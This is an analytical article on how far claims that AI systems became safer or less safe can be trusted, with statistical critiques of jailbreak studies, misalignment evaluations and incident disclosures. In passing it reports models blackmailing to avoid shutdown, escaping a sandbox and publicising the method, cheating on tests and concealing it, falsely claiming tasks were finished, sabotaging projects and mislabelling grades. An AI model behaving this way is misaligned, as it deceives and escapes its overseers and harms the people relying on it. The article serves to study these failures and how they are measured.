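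A trend in incident counts also depends on how an incident is defined. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that separates incidents from hazards, which have not yet caused harm. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) logs a company's warning about its future models as a hazard, so a count that combines incidents and hazards includes some warnings.

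### OpenAI's published cases

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in early September outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, and that the company acknowledged it had not made the episode public. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. By 16 October, the company's page listed 19 cases, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

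The cases on that page rise from none to 19 in a month when plotted by publication date. But OpenAI had found several of the first six long before they were published. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so some cases were published 16 weeks after they were found.

The same cases suggest the opposite trend when plotted by the date they happened, because most happened in May or June. That decline is no more reliable, because OpenAI had less time to discover the later incidents. The four cases added in mid-October all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. By mid-October, the company had had more than three months to discover June's incidents but only a few weeks to discover September's. If only half of incidents are discovered within two months, a recent month with 4 known cases will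 probably end up with 8.

OpenAI also changed the conditions by extending its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should reveal more incidents, and by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should prevent some. Fewer break-ins after the block would show that the block works, not that the models had become less likely to attempt them.

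IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives priority to cases that show new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour or findings that challenge assumptions, so further examples of a familiar fault may never appear. One case can also cover many events, such as the 27 altered task summaries in the first report. OpenAI cautioned that the cases don't reflect how often misalignment occurs (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*) and are not a complete list (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*).

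Even the start of the series is uncertain. Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 cases to January 2026, while Global News puts one of the first six in October 2025. The reports show that these failures can happen and sometimes explain how they did, but they can't show whether failures have become more common.

### The minimum for a safety series

A safety measure needs four things before it can support a claim about a trend:

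- **A fixed test, run on old and new models.** The scenarios, auditor, judge and settings all have to stay the same. When one has to change, the tester should run several older models on both versions to measure the effect. Petri 2 allows comparisons among the models tested with it, but a line from the first version's scores to the third's would need such an overlap.
- **Repeated runs.** A single conversation per scenario can't separate a lasting difference from an unlucky answer. More scenarios help as well. With one conversation in each of 111 scenarios, a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% is only 1.4 standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 430 independent conversations per model.
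- **Stated intervals.** These should treat conversations from the same scenario as related, and give an upper limit when the score is zero. They describe the accuracy of each model's score, so a claim about the trend also needs enough models.
- **A check for evaluation awareness.** The tester should report how often each model says it suspects a test, and the failure rate with and without that suspicion. Because models don't always say so, the tester should also make some scenarios more realistic, confirm that the models still notice the temptation, and see whether the failure rate changes. If it rises more for the newest model than for older ones, part of the apparent improvement came from recognising the test.

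## Calls that AI systems have become safer or less safe

Few public claims that AI has become safer or less safe rest on a series that meets those four conditions. Most compare two models, or compare a new score with an old one from a slightly different test. Six prominent claims from late 2025 and 2026, three in each direction, show how much a reader can still learn from such evidence.

In the verdicts below, a call has held if later evidence supports it as worded, and partly held if the evidence supports only a narrower version. A call is overturned if later evidence contradicts it, and undecided if nothing published since could have settled it.

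### Safeguards that took 40 times longer to break

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of request that its safeguards should block. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one leading model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

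The 40-fold figure compares one test of one model with one test of another. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse. AISI found much less progress on other kinds of request and on models that anyone can download, and it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The effort needed to break recent models also varied widely between companies. AISI doesn't name the two models, so part of the 40-fold gap may reflect differences between companies rather than between generations of models.

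Luck could also account for some of it. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching. If two models are equally well defended, the chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is

2 / (1 + r)

For r = 42, that is 4.7%. On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 1.1 to about 1,600. The testers' description of the work is better evidence than the times. The first model had a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new method.

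AISI's later work doesn't suggest that the improvement continued at that pace. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that in April 2026 AISI needed about six hours to get round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If safeguards had kept improving 40-fold every six months, a model released then should have taken about 280 hours. Six hours looks more like the result of a one-time improvement. The comparison is rough because the article is mainly about hacking, so the six hours may not refer to biological requests.

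The gains can also reverse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects and had changed what they refuse. AISI had given a reason to expect this. Across the models it compared, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and the effort that companies put into defence seemed to matter most. A company can reduce or redirect that effort from one release to the next.

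The call partly held. One heavily defended model was much harder to misuse for biology than another model had been six months earlier, but the evidence doesn't support a 40-fold gain for AI models in general.

### A claim of regress, worked in full

Two months after AISI's report came a call in the other direction. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, reported that newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers more readily than older ones. Professional testers had written 726 hostile prompts, half of them with an image and half in text only. The researchers, who work at the data company Appen, sent the prompts to four models and later to a successor of each. Raters marked every answer on a five-point scale of harm, which produced 82,256 ratings. The attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks that produced something harmful, were:

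| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 9%, 27% | 30%, 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 9%, 19% | 5%, 19% | 12%, 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, 55% | 61%, 50% | 63%, 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, 34% | 47%, 35% | 31%, 33% |

Two of the four model families got worse and two got better. Their average went from 32% to 34%, so the study is not evidence that AI models as a whole became less safe. The claim about Claude deserves more attention because its rate doubled, and we can use the five questions from the start to judge how far to believe it.

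The series has two points, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Both models received the same prompts, which is a strength. But the study has no earlier scores to serve as a baseline, so we can't tell from it how much this rate normally varies from one Claude release to the next.

A panel of 17 people rated the older models, and a different panel of 12 rated the newer ones on the same prompts. The published rates are also inconsistent. The main text puts Sonnet 3.5 below 3%, while the appendix, the source of the table above, gives 9%. Either figure implies a rise for Claude. The discrepancy is more serious for GPT-4o, whose rate on text-only prompts is 4% in one place and 30% in the other. GPT-5 scored 26%, so whether GPT models got better or worse on those prompts depends on which GPT-4o figure is right.

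There is no established count of how often a model is clearly easier to misuse than its predecessor, so the base rate has to be an assumption. Developers try to prevent such misuse, but they also try to stop models refusing harmless requests, and a model that refuses less will sometimes answer when it shouldn't. Ford and colleagues found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often. A base rate of 20% per new model seems reasonable, with 10% and 30% as alternatives.

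Each text-only prompt is paired with a version that includes an image, so a cautious analyst would count 363 independent trials rather than 726 prompts or 82,256 ratings. On that count, the 10-point rise has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points.

That interval ignores the change of raters. The study's statistical model estimates how much individual raters differ in strictness, with a standard deviation of 0.60 on its scale of log-odds. Two panels of these sizes would therefore differ by chance with a standard error of

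0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) = 0.23

On that scale, Claude's harm score rose by 1.20 for prompts with images and 0.23 for text-only prompts, an average of 0.72. That average is about three times the standard error, so an unlucky draw of strict raters probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though it would be enough to explain the rise for text-only prompts.

If a difference in training had made the second panel stricter by 0.7, Claude would hardly have changed, and Pixtral and Qwen would have improved by more than the published figures suggest. The ratings can't rule this out, because a stricter panel raises every model's score together. They are much stronger evidence that Claude got worse *relative to* Pixtral and Qwen.

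Suppose that a rise this large would appear 70% of the time if Sonnet 4.5 really was easier to misuse, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The 10% allows for the raters, and for the fact that a rise in any of the four families could have made the headline. With a base rate of 20%, the chance that the rise is real is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 64%

With a base rate of 10% it is 44%, and with 30% it is 75%.

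To test whether the rise is real, the second panel could rate 200 of Sonnet 3.5's old answers, mixed in with answers from other models. If the panel finds harm in about 9% of them, the rise is real. If it finds harm in about 19%, the change of raters caused it. With 200 answers, the margin of error is 4 to 5 points, small enough to tell these results apart. The test requires only the stored answers, not the old model.

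Rating the old answers again would not show whether the rise was a trend. That would take a third Claude model, tested on the same prompts and marked by the same raters. A rate near 19% would indicate a level shift, one near 29% a continuing rise, and one near 9% a problem specific to Sonnet 4.5. Until somebody makes the first of these checks, the call is undecided, and a fair wording would be:

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers about twice as often as Sonnet 3.5 on one set of 726 hostile prompts, but different people rated the two models. We estimate a 45% to 75% chance that the increase is real, and would withdraw the claim if the people who rated Sonnet 4.5 judged Sonnet 3.5's answers just as harshly.

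AISI's finding and this one cover much the same period, but they don't conflict, because a model can improve on AISI's tests while getting worse on these. AISI tested defences that companies had built against one grave kind of misuse. Ford and colleagues used prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, for which companies have less reason to build special defences.

### The fall in misalignment scores

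Both of those calls concern people who misuse a model, but others concern models that misbehave by themselves. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that misalignment scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool described earlier, fell sharply over 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, but xAI did not. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argued in a post that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", though not solved. He cited "solid evidence" that developers could manage such problems while making models larger.

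Leike also called Petri's score the first alignment metric that developers could "hill-climb on", meaning they could adjust a model's training, see whether the score improved, and repeat. This makes the score more useful for improving models, but a higher score is then weaker evidence that behaviours outside the test have improved.

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt argued that they had not improved nearly as much. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by a nonprofit that works on AI safety, Greenblatt described using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems and, on very hard tasks, often cheated without making it clear. Anthropic's system cards had led Greenblatt to expect much better behaviour. The post gives three possible reasons for the gap:

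- Greenblatt's tasks were harder, longer and less easy to check than most people's.
- Anthropic had tuned its models too closely to its own tests and its own staff's experience.
- Commercial incentives or other biases may have led the company to understate the problems.

One demanding user's experience is a poor guide to how often models misbehave for everyone else, as Greenblatt acknowledges. It is better evidence that the tests miss something, because the trouble appeared on hard, unsupervised tasks, the kind companies increasingly want models to do.

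Greenblatt's account is consistent with the direction of the scores. It describes Opus 4.6 as "significantly better" than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it had been told to do, though the problem remained. The disagreement is mainly about how misaligned the models are and whether they are learning to make their work look good faster than they are learning to do it well.

AISI found similar behaviour in July, under controlled conditions. It ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated at least once, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. So the problem wasn't limited to Greenblatt's way of working or to Anthropic's models. But AISI tested all five at about the same time, so its results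 show how common cheating was in the summer of 2026, not whether it had become more or less common.

AISI also found that more capable models did not cheat more, but it compared only five models. With so few, the correlation between capability and cheating would have to reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so AISI could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### New failures after old ones were fixed

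In 2025, Anthropic researchers showed that models would sometimes blackmail a fictional user to avoid being shut down. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say that the company has since reported substantial progress on those blackmail tests. They then looked for other failures in simulated workplaces and found four kinds: models secretly altered a research project, helped to conceal fraud, gave false labels when grading another model, or coached people to leak confidential information.

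The team wrote scenarios, ran them with Petri, and kept adjusting them until something interesting happened. Such a search will find failures whether or not models are getting safer, so four new ones are little evidence about the trend. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a ranking of models, because they tailored the scenarios to the models they were working with at the time.

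It is easy to see how somebody could misread them. In one scenario, a model works on a research project to which it has objected, and the researchers counted how often it blocked or altered the project without permission. In another, a company founder wants help hiding a payment, and they counted how often the model falsified records. Each model had 20 runs of each scenario. The results for four successive Claude Opus models were:

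| Model | Interfered with the project | Falsified records |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

A commentator who saw only the first column could have announced that Claude was getting less safe at Opus 4.6, safer at Opus 4.7 and less safe again at Opus 4.8. Only the change at Opus 4.7, from 13 to 2, is larger than chance would readily produce (p = 0.0008); the other two have p-values of about 0.2 and 0.4. At Opus 4.8 the two columns also move in opposite directions. All the Opus models told the team when they had interfered, and interfering openly is a much milder fault than the covert sabotage that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro committed in 11 of its 20 runs.

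Ten other models committed no covert sabotage in 20 runs each, which for any one model is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

People who defend the falling scores say the improvements are real for the behaviours tested, and these results fit that claim. Rinehart adds that safety usually comes from this kind of searching, and that each problem found and corrected makes the next one easier. Progress on blackmail is an example. The defence is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't establish how many untested problems remain, or whether developers are fixing problems faster than more capable models produce new ones. In August Anthropic itself described evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

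OpenAI's later models provide evidence for both sides. GPT-6 Astra was significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on its system card. The model's November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is close to the overselling Greenblatt had complained of in Claude. thezvi considers the flat scores a loss because, in thezvi's view, tests become more misleading as models improve. This may be right, but anyone who holds that view should decide beforehand what score would count as an improvement, because otherwise no result could count against it.

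The call partly held. Scores fell in 2025, and later reports support real gains on the behaviours that developers worked on. The claim that alignment is solvable is a prediction, and no score from 2025 could settle it. A forecast in Greenblatt's post can be tested sooner. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problems described in the post will be greatly reduced by April 2027, on tasks equally close to the limits of the models available then, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost gone. Greenblatt also expects similar problems to persist on work that even experts find very hard to check. If the problems are much reduced on that work too, the case for Leike's optimism will be considerably stronger.

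### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it called the model the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

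Both statements can be true because risk depends on how often a model misbehaves, how much people use it without supervision, and how much damage it can do. Suppose a new model takes a harmful action half as often per task as the old one, but people give it five times as many tasks without supervision. Harmful actions become 2.5 times as common. If the new model can also do more damage each time, the risk rises further. A headline with only one of Anthropic's two statements therefore misreports the claim.

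The evidence for good behaviour came from a wide range of tests, while the evidence for risk came mostly from a few dozen significant incidents seen when people at Anthropic used early versions. In one, a tester told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Anthropic saw no clear case of concealment in the final version.

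Anthropic's automated audits had not revealed how serious such incidents could be, because long sessions on networked computers were hard to simulate in them. The tests on which Mythos Preview looked good therefore largely left out the setting in which it had done worst. Anthropic reported this itself and widened the tests, but they still only partly covered such sessions.

Later comparisons with other Claude models depended heavily on the wording of the test. In one of the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, models judged whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant", but the judge was told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. The shares of wrong labels were:

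| Version of the test | Mythos Preview | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 86% | 62% to 83% |
| Stricter definition of "compliant" | 7% | 7% to 23% |
| Original instructions, with the option to decline | 4% | Up to 27% |

Mythos Preview was the worst of the five Claude models in the first version and among the best in the other two, where it mostly declined to give a label rather than give a false one. The percentages come from 90 answers per model, covering only 18 conversations. A reader who saw only one row could argue for or against the April claim, depending on the row.

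In August, Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported that a Mythos model had created fake identities and disguised files during an AISI test, without being told to. AISI had not seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly before. The incident supports the warning about this line of models, but it can't show that Mythos Preview was worse aligned than its predecessors, because the article doesn't identify the version tested.

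Anthropic was also less certain in its August risk report than in its April assessment about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which is one source of danger. The size of that speedup affects how much is at stake if a model misbehaves, but it does not show how often models misbehave.

This call also partly held. The warning about risk has held up well. The claim that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model so far is true on the measures Anthropic used in April, but less clear on measures other researchers have tried since.

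### A test of judging safety research

AI companies hope that models will do much of the research needed to keep later models safe, which requires models to recognise which research ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

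In November Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models and reported that they scored near chance, with GPT-6.2 Astra below it. Bad luck is enough to explain a score somewhat below chance, even though it looks like a reversal when a more capable model does worse than an older one. The test has only 92 pairs, and a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts.

The apparent fall also depends on starting from Fable 5's score, which was the highest of many. If ten models all guessed, the best would score 58% on average. Fable 5 scored only slightly higher, and Baig and colleagues found that no other leading model scored clearly above chance. Fable 5 may well have some ability to judge proposals, but its true rate of agreement is probably below 60%.

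Fable 5 is also the wrong baseline for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the two models come from different companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored near chance in August, and a drop from there to somewhat below chance is weak evidence of any decline.

Guessing gets half the pairs right, so a model that reliably gets far fewer right must be following some preference that the researchers don't share, and may not lack judgement. The August results suggest one such preference. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those belong to the same 92 pairs, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

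Researchers' preferences are also an imperfect standard. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If that is right, a low score may partly reflect hasty labels, though those labels would affect older and newer models alike.

The call that models have become worse at judging safety research is undecided, but a larger test could settle it. The test would need about 390 pairs, four times as many as TASTE contains, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that agrees with researchers 60% of the time from one that agrees 50% of the time. The more modest conclusion that newer models have not clearly improved on TASTE is much better supported.

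The newest of the six calls is also undecided. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### The verdicts

| Call | What it rested on | What came later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards take 40 times longer to break (December 2025) | One test of each of two models, for biological misuse | About six hours for GPT-5.5, and some regressions in GPT-6.2 | Partly held |
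| Alignment increasingly looks solvable | Petri scores that fell over 2025 | Progress on blackmail tests, but cheating and new failures in other settings | Partly held |
| Mythos Preview is the best-aligned model and the riskiest (April 2026) | Anthropic's tests and a few dozen incidents in internal use | Mixed results against other Claude models, and support for the warning about risk | Partly held |
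| Newer GPT and Claude models give more harmful answers (February 2026) | Two models per family, with different raters for each generation | No check of the raters | Undecided |
| Newer models are worse at judging safety research (November 2026) | A rerun of a test with 92 pairs | Nothing yet | Undecided |
| Models are becoming harder to monitor (December 2026) | AISI's tests of models before release | Nothing yet | Undecided |

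All three claims of progress partly held, and all three claims of regress are undecided. This doesn't mean that claims of progress are more reliable, because two of the claims of regress are only weeks or days old and the third is hard for outsiders to check.

The six cases also do not show how often safety calls fail in general. None has been overturned, but even if all six were settled with no failures, that would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. They are also not a random sample, because each attracted attention and left enough of a record to examine. The verdicts depend on wording too. Of two claims about the same two tests, "One model's safeguards against biological misuse were much harder to break" held, while "AI safeguards improved 40-fold in six months" did not.
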